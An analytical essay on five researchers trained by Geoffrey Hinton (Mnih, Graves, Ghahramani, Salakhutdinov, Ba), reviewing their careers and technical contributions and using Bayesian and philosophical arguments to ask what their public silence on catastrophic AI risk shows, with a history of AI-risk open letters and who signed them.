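# Hinton's quieter former students and postdocs, and what their silence on AI risk shows

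## Five researchers trained by Geoffrey Hinton, and what counts as silence

Geoffrey Hinton is a British-Canadian computer scientist who helped to develop artificial neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting the strengths of the connections between many simple units. Almost every prominent AI system today is a neural network. Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield for that work. Since leaving Google in May 2023, he has also been one of the best-known scientists to warn that AI could destroy humanity. Many of the people he trained went on to build important AI systems or help run laboratories, and some of them have said far less about this risk than he has. Volodymyr Mnih, Alex Graves, Zoubin Ghahramani, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Jimmy Ba seem to be clear cases. It makes sense to ask whether their silence shows what they believe only after checking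 whether each of them is as quiet as he seems.

Hinton said on the BBC's *Newsnight* in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", though he added that nobody knows how to estimate such a thing, according to NDTV Profit's *10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable* (2026). Infobae's *Quizá en 10 años o menos* (2026) reports that he used to think 30 to 50 years were left and now thinks it may be ten or fewer. According to 444's *14 hónapon belül várja az első világszintű AI-szabotázsakciót az AI alapjainak Nobel-díjas* (2026), a Hungarian account of his *Guardian* interview, he does not call himself a "doomer" and still thinks AI could bring a bright future, but he said humanity might turn out to have been better off without it. He is describing catastrophic risk, the chance that AI causes harm on the scale of mass death or a permanent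 loss of human control, with extinction as the worst case.

### The five careers

Ghahramani has the oldest tie to Hinton of the five. He took his doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1995 and then went to Toronto as a postdoc. Hinton's *Curriculum Vitae* (2024) lists four journal papers they published together between 1997 and 2000. In 1998 Hinton moved to London to found the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit at University College London, where Ghahramani also worked.

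Ghahramani works on probabilistic machine learning, in which a program keeps a probability for every possible explanation of its data instead of choosing the single best one. The practical benefit is a measure of how far to trust each prediction. Under Bayes' rule, the probability of a parameter setting $\theta$ after seeing data $D$ is proportional to its probability beforehand times the probability it gave to the data, or $p(\theta \mid D) \propto p(D \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)$. This is usually hard to calculate. One of his papers with Hinton deals with systems that switch between several modes of behaviour, as a sleeper's breathing might alternate between regular and interrupted. With $M$ modes and $T$ moments in time there are $M^T$ possible histories of switching, too many to compute for any long recording. Ghahramani and Hinton therefore used a simpler distribution and adjusted it to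 match the true one as closely as its form allowed.

Ghahramani co-founded a start-up, Geometric Intelligence, which became Uber's AI laboratory, and he later became Uber's chief scientist and vice-president for AI. He was also the first Cambridge director of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for research in AI and data science. *Zoubin Ghahramani*, a 2024 speaker's biography from MIT Technology Review, lists him as a vice-president at Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, and a professor at Cambridge. If that is still true, then of the five he is the most senior manager still at a large company.

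Salakhutdinov was thinking of giving up AI when he met Hinton in 2004. Hinton drew him into a project on a new way of training networks with many layers, and in 2006 the two published a paper in *Science* on compressing data with such networks. Salakhutdinov finished his doctorate in 2009 with a thesis called "Learning deep generative models". Sam Roweis, another former postdoc of Hinton's, co-supervised him, according to NYU's *Students, Postdocs and Other Collaborators*.

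He is best known for the deep Boltzmann machine. Hinton had invented the original Boltzmann machine in the 1980s with David Ackley and Terry Sejnowski, and the Nobel citation mentions it. It is a network of on-off units in which every overall pattern has an energy, and low-energy patterns are the probable ones. Training lowers the energy of patterns that resemble the data and raises the energy of those that the network produces when it runs freely. The change to the weight between units $i$ and $j$ is proportional to

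$$\langle s_i s_j \rangle_{\text{data}} - \langle s_i s_j \rangle_{\text{model}},$$

where each bracket is the average of how often both units are on together, first with real data fed in and then without. Computing the second average exactly means summing over every pattern the network could take, and the number of patterns doubles with each added unit. Salakhutdinov's deep version arranges the hidden units in layers, with two-way connections between neighbouring layers and none within a layer. He and Hinton estimated the data average with a fast approximation to the state of the hidden units. For the model average they kept a set of simulated patterns running from one training step to the next. The machine needs no labelled examples, and it can generate new images as well as recognise old ones.

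Apple hired Salakhutdinov as its first director of AI research in 2016. He left in 2020 to return to Carnegie Mellon University, where he is a professor. In June 2023 he joined the board of Felix Smart, a company that uses AI to care for plants and animals. Biographical pages about him go out of date quickly, and the University of Toronto's *Six degrees of separation*, a profile of Hinton's circle, still describes him as newly arrived at Apple. He held the Apple job and a Carnegie Mellon post at the same time, so confirming that he is a professor does not rule out a company role as well in late 2026.

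Graves took his doctorate at the Technical University of Munich in 2008 under Jürgen Schmidhuber, who has publicly disputed how much credit Hinton deserves for the field's founding ideas. He was a postdoc with Schmidhuber, then with Hinton in Toronto. His joint paper with Hinton from the Toronto period, on speech recognition, dates from 2013. There is less reason to expect Graves or Ghahramani to have taken on Hinton's opinions, since both had developed as researchers before they joined his group.

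The speech paper rested on Graves's earlier work with recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time and carry forward a summary of what came before. A recording has far more time slices than the transcript has letters, and nobody marks which slice belongs to which letter. Graves's method, connectionist temporal classification, has the network output a letter or a blank for each slice. A rule then merges repeats and deletes blanks, so that "cc-aa-t" becomes "cat". The probability of "cat" is the sum of the probabilities of all the sequences that reduce to it. Training raises that sum, so nobody has to match letters to sound by hand. In 2009 a network trained this way won several contests in reading connected handwriting, becoming the first recurrent network to win such competitions.

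At DeepMind in London, Graves went on to develop the Neural Turing Machine, which he and two colleagues published in 2014. It connects a neural network to a separate block of memory, roughly like a computer's processor and its working memory. The network reads by taking a weighted average of the memory's rows, $r = \sum_i w_i M_i$, and writes by partly erasing and adding to rows using the same kind of weights. Because the weights vary smoothly, the ordinary training method for neural networks can train the whole machine, including where it reads and what it stores. It learned simple procedures, such as copying and sorting a list, from examples alone. A successor, the differentiable neural computer, appeared in *Nature* in 2016 and could plan routes on the London Underground. Graves has since left DeepMind. In 2023 he published Bayesian Flow Networks, a method for generating data, and by September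 2025 he was a staff research scientist at InstaDeep, an AI company owned by the drug maker BioNTech. That is the latest firm information about him, and it is about a year old.

Mnih is the plainest case of a Hinton student. He finished his doctorate in 2013 with a thesis on labelling aerial photographs by machine, and joined DeepMind, a company that Hinton had advised since 2012. There he led the work on deep Q-networks, which play video games from the screen alone. The name comes from Q-learning, an older method in which a program learns a value $Q(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in situation $s$: the total reward to expect from that action if it plays well afterwards. After each move the program shifts its estimate towards

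$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'),$$

that is, the reward $r$ it just received plus the value of the best action in the new situation $s'$, discounted by a factor $\gamma$ a little below one. A table of such values is impossible when each situation is a screen full of pixels, so Mnih and his colleagues had a deep network estimate them.

Networks trained like this tended to become unstable, partly because successive frames of a game are nearly identical and partly because the target changes whenever the network does. The team stored past moves and trained on random samples of them, and it computed the targets with an older copy of the network that it updated only occasionally. In *Nature* in 2015 they reported results on 49 Atari games, using the same design and settings for all of them. The program reached more than three quarters of a professional human tester's score on 29 of the games.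 The paper did much to start the field of deep reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error with deep networks), and the agents that Hinton now worries about descend partly from its approach.

Older biographies place both Mnih and Ghahramani at Google DeepMind. In August 2026, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*, Hassabis gave up the chief executive's job to become chairman, and Koray Kavukcuoglu took over. Jeff Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le left to start their own company. Axios named neither Mnih nor Ghahramani, but it also mentioned several unnamed top researchers who had gone to rival laboratories, so the omission is only weak evidence that the two men stayed.

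Ba's tie to Hinton is well documented, but the dates of his doctorate are not. The University of Toronto's outdated page *Geoffrey Hinton's current PhD and master's students* lists two people, including Jimmy Lei Ba. The usual date for his doctorate, 2018, appears in Hindustan Times' *Jimmy Ba says bye to xAI*, which took it from Grokipedia, xAI's AI-written encyclopedia. Hinton and Ba wrote at least three papers together between 2016 and 2019, including one with Mnih on giving networks a short-term memory.

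Two of Ba's contributions are part of the routine of training large neural networks. One is Adam, an optimiser, meaning a rule for turning errors into changes of weights. He published it in 2014 with Diederik Kingma, then a doctoral student of Max Welling, who had himself been a postdoc with Hinton. For every weight, Adam keeps a running average $m$ of the recent gradients (the slopes that show which way to move the weight) and a running average $v$ of their squares. It then changes the weight by

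$$-\alpha \, \frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v} + \epsilon},$$

where the hats mark a correction for the averages starting at zero, $\alpha$ sets the step size and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A weight whose gradients keep pointing the same way moves at nearly full step, and one whose gradients jump about moves less. His other contribution, layer normalisation, came out in 2016 with Jamie Ryan Kiros and Hinton. It takes the inputs to all the units in one layer, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation, which keeps the numbers in a workable range as they pass through many layers. Earlier practice computed these statistics over a batch of examples, which suits recurrent networks badly, while layer normalisation needs only one example at a time. The transformer, the design behind current chatbots, uses it.

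Ba taught at Toronto and in 2023 became one of the twelve founders of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, where he worked on the Grok models (Business Today, *Elon Musk's xAI sees co founder exit, Jimmy Ba bids farewell*). He reported directly to Musk and ran a large part of the company until late 2025, when two other founders took over several of his duties, according to Sofokleous10's *Δύο αποχωρήσεις ιδρυτικών στελεχών από την xAI του Μασκ* (2026), a Greek summary of Business Insider's reporting. He left in February 2026 with a farewell post that called the year "the most consequential" for the future of the species (Arroyo, *xAI co-founders Jimmy Ba, Tony Wu join exodus from Musk's AI startup*, Bloomberg, 2026). A news search on 4 December 2026 found no later position for him. Accounts differ on whether he is still on the Toronto faculty. Hindustan Times, again relying on Grokipedia, described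 him as an associate professor there, while The Decoder's *Half of xAI's co-founders have now left Elon Musk's AI startup* (2026) described him as a former professor.

### The wider lineage

Many more people than these five took a doctorate under Hinton or worked in his group as postdocs. Hinton's curriculum vitae gives the number of completed doctorates as 37 but lists 38 people, the same 38 as on the University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton's former PhD students*. Radford Neal, who wrote his thesis on Bayesian learning in neural networks, and Richard Zemel, now a professor at Columbia University, both finished in 1994. Brendan Frey finished in 1997 and later founded Deep Genomics, which applies deep learning to genetic mutations. Yee Whye Teh (2003) became a professor at Oxford. Simon Osindero (2004), whose co-supervisor was Peter Dayan, wrote a much-cited 2006 paper on deep belief networks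 with Hinton and Teh. Dayan had come to Hinton as a postdoc after a doctorate at Edinburgh, and he now directs the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics in Tübingen. Max Welling was also a postdoc, and he and Hinton published four journal papers together between 2003 and 2006. Alex Krizhevsky is a borderline case. He was Hinton's graduate student when the two of them and Ilya Sutskever built AlexNet, the image-recognition program whose victory in a 2012 contest persuaded much of the field to take up deep learning. His name is missing from the list of completed doctorates, although his years in Toronto fall well within the period it covers. Ba's name is missing too, but the list stops in 2016, before Ba is supposed to have finished.

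Mnih, Graves, Ghahramani, Salakhutdinov and Ba were chosen because they seem quiet, so they cannot show how common silence is among the people Hinton trained. Others he trained have spoken about catastrophic risk, including Sutskever, who took his doctorate in 2012, and Yann LeCun, a sceptic who joined Hinton's group as a postdoc after a doctorate in Paris. A proper comparison would start from all 38 doctorates and every postdoc, whatever each of them has said. The five are still useful because their careers differ enough to test several explanations for a person's silence. They include a senior manager at a large company, a professor who has moved in and out of industry, a researcher at a smaller firm, and a founder who has recently left.

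### Four things that people call silence

A public stance is a signed statement, interview, talk, post or paper in which a person says how serious catastrophic risk from AI is. Silence means that a stated search found no public stance, which doesn't show what the person thinks. In everyday use, the word "silence" covers at least four situations.

Sometimes a researcher has made no statement at all. That is the hardest claim to establish, because it depends on how thorough the search was, and these five are awkward to search for. Hinton's list includes both Vlad Mnih and Andriy Mnih, who each went on to machine learning research. Alex Graves shares his name with an American television director. Ba signs papers as Jimmy Lei Ba or J. L. Ba, and colleagues call Salakhutdinov Russ. Spoken remarks are even harder to find, since a text search will miss a panel discussion that nobody transcribed.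 A finding of "nothing" should therefore include the places searched and the date.

A researcher may have spoken only about nearer harms, such as biased decisions, faked images or lost jobs. That person is silent about catastrophic risk, but it would be false to write that they have never discussed the dangers of AI. Talking about one danger also does not show that a person dismisses the other. Hinton himself worries in public about unemployment and cyberattacks as well as extinction. A researcher who mentions only bias may think it the more pressing problem, or may just have answered an interviewer's question.

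Some public statements on AI risk draw little notice, such as a sentence near the end of a technical paper, an answer at a workshop, or a name among hundreds under an open letter. A person who has made one is not silent, however few people heard it. Fame explains much of the difference in how widely statements are reported. Within days of Hinton's *Newsnight* interview, news sites in India and Argentina were carrying his 10% figure, while the same words from Graves at a machine learning conference would probably have gone unreported. Observers who go by what they remember reading will count many people who have made such statements as silent. Poor coverage cannot make a silent person look outspoken, so it can only lead observers to overcount the silent.

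"Refused to comment" is an accurate description only if someone reports having asked, however long the researcher has said nothing. A journalist's report that a researcher declined to discuss extinction shows that the researcher had a chance to speak and didn't take it, which a lack of public statements can't show. Even so, the refusal may have come from a company's press office, and an unanswered email may never have reached the researcher.

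## When not speaking is evidence of what someone believes

An argument from silence is an inference that someone does not believe something because they have not said it. It is only as strong as the expectation that they would have said it if they believed it. Historians have long faced this problem because they often have to judge what an ancient writer knew from what the surviving books leave out.

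Walter Richard Cassels, a Victorian critic of orthodox Christianity, argued in this way about Papias, a second-century bishop. Eusebius, a later church historian who described many books that no longer exist, never mentioned that Papias knew the Gospels of Luke and John. Cassels concluded that Papias did not know them, and so that they either did not yet exist or had no authority. Milstead (2018), in *Religion and Arguments from Silence*, tests the reasoning with a method from Timothy McGrew's 2014 article "The Argument from Silence". McGrew breaks the expectation of hearing something into three probabilities:

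$$P(N \mid H) \times P(R \mid H, N) \times P(S \mid H, N, R).$$

Here $H$ is the supposed fact, $N$ means that the author noticed it, $R$ that he recorded it, and $S$ that the record survived and historians know of it. The product is roughly the chance that we would have evidence if $H$ were true. If someone starts at even odds and gives each step a probability of 0.9, finding no record should raise their probability that $H$ is false from 50% to 79%. With 0.67 at each step, the figure stays under 60%. Cassels needed six steps, since Papias had to notice the Gospels, write about them and leave a text that lasted, and then Eusebius had to do the same with what he read in Papias. With 0.6 at each of the six steps, the probability is about 51%, so the silence is almost no evidence that $H$ is false.

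For a researcher trained by Hinton, the steps are that he came to think the risk serious, that he said so in public, and that a search would find what he said. Relying on newspapers adds a reporter to the chain, in the place of Eusebius. Nobody knows the probabilities of these steps. John Lange, who wrote on the same problem in 1966, thought that it might be impossible to determine them for a one-off event, and that historians would have to rely on hunches. Milstead suggests trying the highest and lowest values that a reasonable person could accept. That helps when the range is narrow, but for scientists and open letters it is wide, because a worried scientist's chance of signing one could plausibly be 10% or 90%.

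The same condition has a more general form. Young, Madsen and Yousefi (2023), in *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, write it with a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is:

$$\frac{P(H \mid e)}{P(\neg H \mid e)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)} \times \frac{P(e \mid H)}{P(e \mid \neg H)}.$$

The odds after seeing the evidence $e$ are the odds before it times this ratio. Bertrand Russell imagined a china teapot orbiting the Sun, too small to detect from Earth. We would see no sign of the teapot whether it existed or not, so the ratio is 1 and the lack of evidence should change nobody's mind. When someone says nothing after their partner accuses them of an affair, their silence is some evidence of guilt, because an innocent person would be more likely to deny it.

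Silence can be weak evidence even when speech was never very likely. Brewer argues in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?* that absence can count even when researchers did not strongly expect to find evidence, since geologists who study the distant past routinely rely on absences and rarely expect to find much. He thinks such appeals are valuable because they give researchers a framework for investigating related hypotheses. Similarly, the silence of Hinton's former students may be most useful as a reason to find out whether anyone asked them, what their contracts allowed and what they said in places that few people looked.

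### Silence as agreement

The philosopher Sanford Goldberg has a theory of conversation that counts against reading the quiet of Hinton's former students as disagreement with him. *Conversational silence, reconsidered* (Klieber, 2024) describes the theory, drawing on Goldberg's 2020 book *Conversational Pressure*. Goldberg holds that when someone makes an assertion in conversation and a listener stays visibly silent, the speaker may presume that the listener has not rejected it. In Klieber's example, Charly tells Burcu that Queen's best-selling single was "Killer Queen". Burcu knows that it was "Bohemian Rhapsody". If Burcu says nothing, Charly may presume that Burcu does not object.

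Goldberg's reason is that conversation is cooperative, so a listener who silently rejects a claim misleads the others about their own view. In his stronger versions, the speaker may presume that a silent listener accepts the claim or, where people are trying to exchange reliable information, believes it. None of these presumptions holds in every case. For example, objecting may be impractical in a large crowd, or it may be rude or dangerous. The matter may also be too trivial to dispute, or the speaker may be a talkative stranger on a train.

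A television interview does not meet Goldberg's test. Hinton was not talking to Mnih or Graves on *Newsnight*, and nobody expects a former student to contact the BBC to disagree with him. Klieber also distinguishes a listener who says nothing from a speaker who leaves out a subject, and she takes Goldberg to be discussing the listener. Scientists who publish papers and give talks without mentioning catastrophic risk are leaving out a subject. Goldberg's presumption might apply if Hinton made his case over dinner and a former student did not object, but the public would not know about it.

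Even in conversation, the presumption has critics. In *Silence and Objecting*, Lackey (2018) argues that the reasons for keeping quiet that Goldberg treats as exceptions are in fact ordinary. People may be saving their objections for when they will count, or they may lack the standing to object. They may be shy, tired, thinking about an ill relative, or from a culture that discourages objecting. The linguist Vernon Jensen listed both approval and disapproval among the meanings of silence. Since the reasons vary so much and outsiders usually cannot see which one applies, Lackey doubts that we can in general infer anything from silence.

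Klieber reports Goldberg's reply that we also believe what people tell us by default, although many things can defeat that trust. She answers with cases in which silence conveys dissent and none of his exceptions apply, and concludes that what a silence means depends on the particular case. *Silence, Dissent and Common Ground* (2021) ties the meaning to how cooperative the setting seems, so that the same silence can express assent, suspended judgement or dissent. Tanesini argues in *Speech in non-ideal conditions* that the norm of hearing silence as acceptance is itself part of the problem, because it can help to silence those with less power. The case-by-case view suits Hinton's former students better, because they are scattered across companies and universities and nobody has put the question to all of them in one setting.

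A speaker's motives can reverse what their silence suggests. Young and colleagues modelled a source who wants an audience to believe a claim but is reluctant to lie. Such a person says nothing when the truth is awkward, so their silence suggests that the claim is false. To test whether people reason this way, the researchers gave 325 British participants eight short dialogues in which a politician ignored a question about a government tax reform. In some, the question was whether the reform had improved the nation's wealth, and in others whether it had worsened the nation's debt. The politician was either the finance minister or a junior member with no role in finance, and was asked either in Parliament, where lying was illegal, or in the street.

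Participants took silence on the flattering question as a sign that the reform had failed, and silence on the damaging one as a sign that it had worked. The effect was larger for the minister and larger in Parliament. A separate group of 49 people supplied starting assumptions about the politicians, and the model's predictions from those assumptions accounted for 98% of the variation in the average answers, though there were only eight averages. The study did not test whether participants interpreted the silence correctly.

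Suppose a reporter asks an executive whether AI could cause a catastrophe, and he says nothing. If his company wants the public to feel safe, the model implies that a listener should lean towards thinking he is worried, because a confident executive with that motive would have said so. But the inference holds only if someone asked him and he was free to reassure. A company rule against commenting would keep him silent whether he was confident or worried. His motive may also be uncertain, since a company can gain from stressing how powerful its products are as well as from playing down their dangers.

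### What a missing signature is worth

Open letters make the problem easier to put into numbers, because anyone can check who signed. Suppose that a share $c$ of some group is concerned about catastrophic risk, that each concerned person signs a given statement with probability $s$, and that unconcerned people never sign. The non-signers are then everyone except the share $cs$ who signed, and the concerned people among them make up $c(1-s)$ of the group. The chance that a given non-signer is concerned is therefore

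$$\frac{c(1-s)}{1-cs}.$$

If fifty of a hundred people are concerned and $s$ is 10%, five sign and ninety-five do not. Forty-five of those ninety-five are concerned, or 47%, so a missing signature lowers the estimate by three points. If $s$ is 50%, twenty-five of the seventy-five non-signers are concerned, or 33%. If $s$ is 90%, only five of fifty-five are, or 9%. Not signing is therefore strong evidence that someone is unconcerned if they would almost certainly have signed otherwise, but it is nearly worthless as evidence about someone who rarely signs anything.

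The base rate, the share of a wider group who hold a view, matters as well. With $s$ at 50%, a base rate of 80% falls to 67% for a non-signer, and a base rate of 20% falls to 11%. Surveys of AI researchers give some idea of the base rate.

In practice, $s$ depends on whether a concerned researcher hears of the letter, agrees with its wording and is willing to put his name to it. If he had a 60% chance of hearing of it and a 50% chance of signing once he had, $s$ would be 30%, and a missing signature would lower the probability of concern from 50% to 41%. Some people share a letter's worry but object to its demands, which lowers $s$ further. The assumption that unconcerned people never sign is also too simple. If 5% of them signed out of courtesy or friendship, the 47% in the first example would become 49%.

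Counting the letters a person did not sign can also overstate the evidence. If a concerned researcher had an independent 10% chance of signing each of three letters, not signing any of them would lower the estimated chance that someone is concerned to 42%. But someone who dislikes open letters will probably ignore all three for the same reason, and then the second and third missing signatures add no further evidence.

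Silence in the full sense needs one more term, because sceptics such as LeCun speak too. If an unconcerned person states their view publicly with probability $d$, and a concerned person does so with probability $s$, then the chance that a silent person is concerned is

$$\frac{c(1-s)}{c(1-s)+(1-c)(1-d)}.$$

If concerned people and sceptics are equally likely to speak, silence is not evidence of either view. If half the group is concerned, 10% of the concerned speak and 30% of the sceptics do, a silent person has a 56% chance of being concerned. Silence is evidence for the view whose holders are less likely to speak, and nobody can tell which view that is by looking only at the people who said nothing.

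### Why five quiet people cannot stand for the lineage

A selection effect is a distortion that arises when someone chooses cases for the feature they are studying. Suppose that half the people Hinton trained were concerned and that $s$, the chance that a concerned person signs, were 10%. Each person would then have a 95% chance of not signing, and five picked at random would all be non-signers 77% of the time ($0.95^5$). If none were concerned, five picked at random would always be non-signers. Five non-signers in a random draw would therefore raise the probability that none were concerned only slightly, from an assumed 50% to about 56%. If $s$ were 50%, five picked at random would all be non-signers only 24% of the time, and the evidence would be much stronger.

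Mnih, Graves, Ghahramani, Salakhutdinov and Ba were picked because they did not sign. This method would produce five non-signers whether many people in the group were worried or none were, as long as at least five had not signed. The five therefore have a likelihood ratio of 1 as evidence about the group. Each man's missing signature is still evidence about his own views, with the strength given by the formula.

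Counting signatures across the whole lineage can supply evidence about the group. The list of 38 doctorates should exclude anyone who died or left research before the letters circulated. If half of the 38 were concerned and each concerned person had a 10% chance of signing, we should expect about two signatures, with a 14% chance of finding none. We would expect the same number if only a tenth were concerned but half of those signed. The count therefore estimates only the product $cs$, where $c$ is the share who were concerned and $s$ is the probability that a concerned person signed. Separating the two requires other evidence, such as an anonymous survey.

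The count also needs a comparison with other senior researchers in the same field. If Hinton's former students signed about as often, their silence would be typical of AI researchers and would have little to do with Hinton.

### Six readings of the same silence

Lackey lists reasons people keep quiet in conversation, and many of them also apply to people who leave a subject out of their public work. The silence of Hinton's former students has at least six possible explanations, and each predicts something an outsider could find.

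| Reading | What would favour it |
|---|---|
| The researcher disagrees with Hinton | He gives a low estimate of the risk when someone asks him, or disputes Hinton's reasoning in a talk or paper |
| He is concerned but holds back | He speaks out soon after leaving an employer, or a colleague describes earlier private warnings on the record |
| He lacks interest, or does not claim expertise | He declines on those grounds, and also avoids other questions outside his technical work |
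| He thinks others already speak for him | He endorses Hinton's position when someone asks, or passes on others' warnings without adding his own |
| He dislikes publicity | He gives few interviews on any subject, including his own successes |
| He has spoken and people missed it | A wider search finds a recording, a footnote or an interview in another language |

Some of these observations fit more than one row. A researcher who speaks out within months of leaving a company may have been holding back, or may have changed his mind while AI was changing quickly. A dated email or a colleague's record of an earlier conversation could show which. "I'm not an expert on that" can be a sincere answer or a polite way to end the discussion. It would be more convincing from someone who gives the same answer about AI and jobs, or AI and copyright, than from someone who comments freely on both.

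Lackey has in mind people with little power, such as students facing a teacher or prisoners facing a guard. Hinton's former students are mostly senior figures now, but they would be contradicting a former teacher who has a Nobel Prize. If gratitude or deference makes open disagreement awkward, some of it will stay hidden. An employer that disliked alarming statements would instead lead them to hide concern. These pressures hide opposite views, and their strength may differ between a professor and a company vice-president.

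Someone may seem silent only because we missed what they said, which is the easiest explanation to test and the easiest to forget. In *Having wrong assumptions about news coverage*, Goldberg describes a friend who denied that extreme world poverty had fallen over two decades, saying he would have heard about it. It had fallen, but the decline had received little news coverage. Goldberg accepts the same reasoning from a sports fan who worries that the team will trade its star player, because the press would report the trade at once. Someone who assumes they would have heard if Graves had ever discussed AI risk, and concludes that Graves never has, is reasoning like the friend.

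### How much weight the pioneers' opinions deserve

People ask what Hinton's students think partly because they give Hinton's own opinion so much weight. *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers*, a forum essay written soon after he began warning the public, examines whether the opinions of Hinton, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio (a professor in Montreal who shares Hinton's worries) deserve that weight. A friend of the essay's writer had dismissed the danger, then changed his mind because of Hinton. The writer thinks the friend's view shifted too far.

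The case in favour starts with experience. The three had worked on neural networks for 30 to 40 years. They chose them when most of the field preferred symbolic AI, which applies explicit rules to symbols, and kept working on them through the lean years from the late 1990s to the mid-2000s. They made an unpopular prediction about how AI would develop, and they were right. Researchers who backed less successful approaches do not have that record.

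The essay's writer counters that long experience makes the three no better placed than other deep learning experts, and that people building the newest models know more about the details. The three may also have been right for the wrong reason. They favoured neural networks because brains are made of something similar, but the method probably succeeded because it can represent data in very many dimensions, which has little to do with biology. One commenter replied that they copied the brain because of its high capabilities, and so found designs with high capabilities. The writer answered that this was still a bet on biology, and that nobody had worked out from first principles how well networks would improve with more data and computing power.

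Almost nobody, including the pioneers, foresaw how fast AI would advance in the years before the essay. Physicists estimating the power of the first atomic bomb could calculate from a theory, but forecasters of superintelligence have nothing comparable. The writer therefore gives any single expert less weight on this question than on most others, while still giving the three more weight than most other sources. The disagreement among the three supports this caution, because LeCun's credentials are as good as Hinton's and he reaches the opposite conclusion.

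The writer cites a 2023 interview in which Hinton traced his worry about AI to his work on a learning method meant to be closer to the brain's. He came to think that backpropagation, the standard method for training networks, was better than anything modelled on the brain. Other specialists can examine that claim, and former students who know both subjects are well placed to do so. An argument from one of them about backpropagation would be worth more than a signature.

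The objection that the pioneers have fallen behind the newest models would, if anything, make their students' opinions more valuable. Ba, for example, was working on large models at xAI until early 2026. But knowing how to build such a system is different from knowing what it will do to society, and a student's agreement with Hinton would not be independent if he had picked up the view in Hinton's laboratory. Agreement from Graves or Ghahramani, who trained elsewhere first, would count for a little more. Reasoned disagreement from any of them would count for even more, because a shared education and personal loyalty both push towards agreeing with Hinton.

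## Who signed public statements on AI risk and who did not

Several public statements since 2015 relate to the risks of AI, but their wording differs so much that signing one can mean something quite different from signing another. Hinton signed at least five. The one closest to his own warnings is a single sentence about extinction from May 2023. An October 2024 copy of its list of signers includes two people he trained, Ilya Sutskever and Simon Osindero, but not Mnih, Graves, Ghahramani, Salakhutdinov or Ba.

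### The letters of 2015 and their successors

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that the MIT physicist Max Tegmark helped to found, organised the earliest of these statements. Galef (2015) announced the open letter on 11 January in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*. Its signers recommended more research on making AI "robust and beneficial" and wrote that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do" (Future of Life Institute, 2015, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*). They wanted to avoid "potential pitfalls" but named none, and they did not mention extinction or people losing control of machines.

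CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), from a Cambridge centre that studies threats to human survival, reported over 70 signatories on the first day, including DeepMind's three co-founders. The list grew over the following months, and nearly 7,000 people had signed when *AI Magazine* reprinted the letter as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The Future of Life Institute's own counter later stood at 11,251. The institute says that it confirms each signature by email, filters out spam and duplicates, and has a staff member review the rest. It marks a signature as "verified" only if it has also been in touch with the signer or found a public declaration of signing. Confirming an email address does not establish which Alex Graves signed, so a match on a common name would count as evidence only if an affiliation were listed with it.

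The institute's short list of prominent signers has fewer than 90 names, under 1% of the total. Hinton, LeCun and Sutskever are on it. None of the five is, but that is only weak evidence that they are missing from the separate full list, which has another 11,000 names. Signing would not have been a public stance on catastrophic risk, because the letter does not state how serious that risk is. Hinton and LeCun both signed it, and they now disagree completely about the risk of extinction from AI.

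In July 2015 Stuart Russell, a professor at Berkeley, and Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, presented a second letter at a conference in Buenos Aires. It concerned weapons that choose and attack targets without human intervention, such as armed quadcopters that hunt for people who fit a description. Signers feared an arms race and asked for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". Tegmark (2015), in *Open letter on AI weapons*, reported over 1,700 signatures from AI and robotics researchers and over 11,000 from other people. Portside's *Autonomous Weapons* gives 2,274 and 12,904, and Ecohustler gives later counts of 3,462 and 18,909. Portside names a dozen of the researchers who signed, including Hinton, LeCun and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. Russell told Communications of the ACM that the letter did not bind signers beyond urging the ban, and that someone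 could in theory sign it and, without contradiction, work on AI weapons to defend their country.

Two later documents asked for more specific commitments. The first was a 2017 letter from company founders to the United Nations. The Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017) gives the full list of signatories, with a count of 110. Hinton signed as founder of DNNresearch, the company he had started with Sutskever and Krizhevsky and sold to Google. None of the five signed. The second was a pledge not to work on autonomous weapons, which more than 2,400 people signed a year later, according to Defense One's *Google DeepMind Researchers Join Pledge Not to Work in Lethal AI* (2018). Its reporter wrote that DeepMind's founders and top researchers had signed, but it is unclear whether "top researchers" includes Mnih.

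### The two statements of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a call for AI laboratories to pause training for at least six months on systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The institute counted 31,810 signatures. Bengio and Elon Musk signed, according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*.

Hinton did not sign the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development. He explained that May that if people in America stopped working on AI, people in China would carry on. LeCun did not sign either, and he wrote on Twitter that he disagreed with the letter's premise. They were the two best-known people in this story who refused the pause, and they held opposite views of the danger, so anyone who had used the list of signatures to work out Hinton's opinion in April 2023 would have got it wrong.

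The extinction statement followed on 30 May, organised by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit directed by Dan Hendrycks. Its full text is one sentence, which holds that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In the Center's *Statement on AI Risk*, the organisers explained that people can find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that they wanted experts to see how many others took those risks seriously. Fortune (2023) counted over 300 signers at the release. According to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), signatures were confirmed by email or personal contact. The Center's web form asked for a title, an affiliation and a work email address.

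Of these statements, this one is the most useful evidence about the five. It is about the danger Hinton describes and makes no demand that a worried person might think impractical. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed it, so signing did not require opposing the industry.

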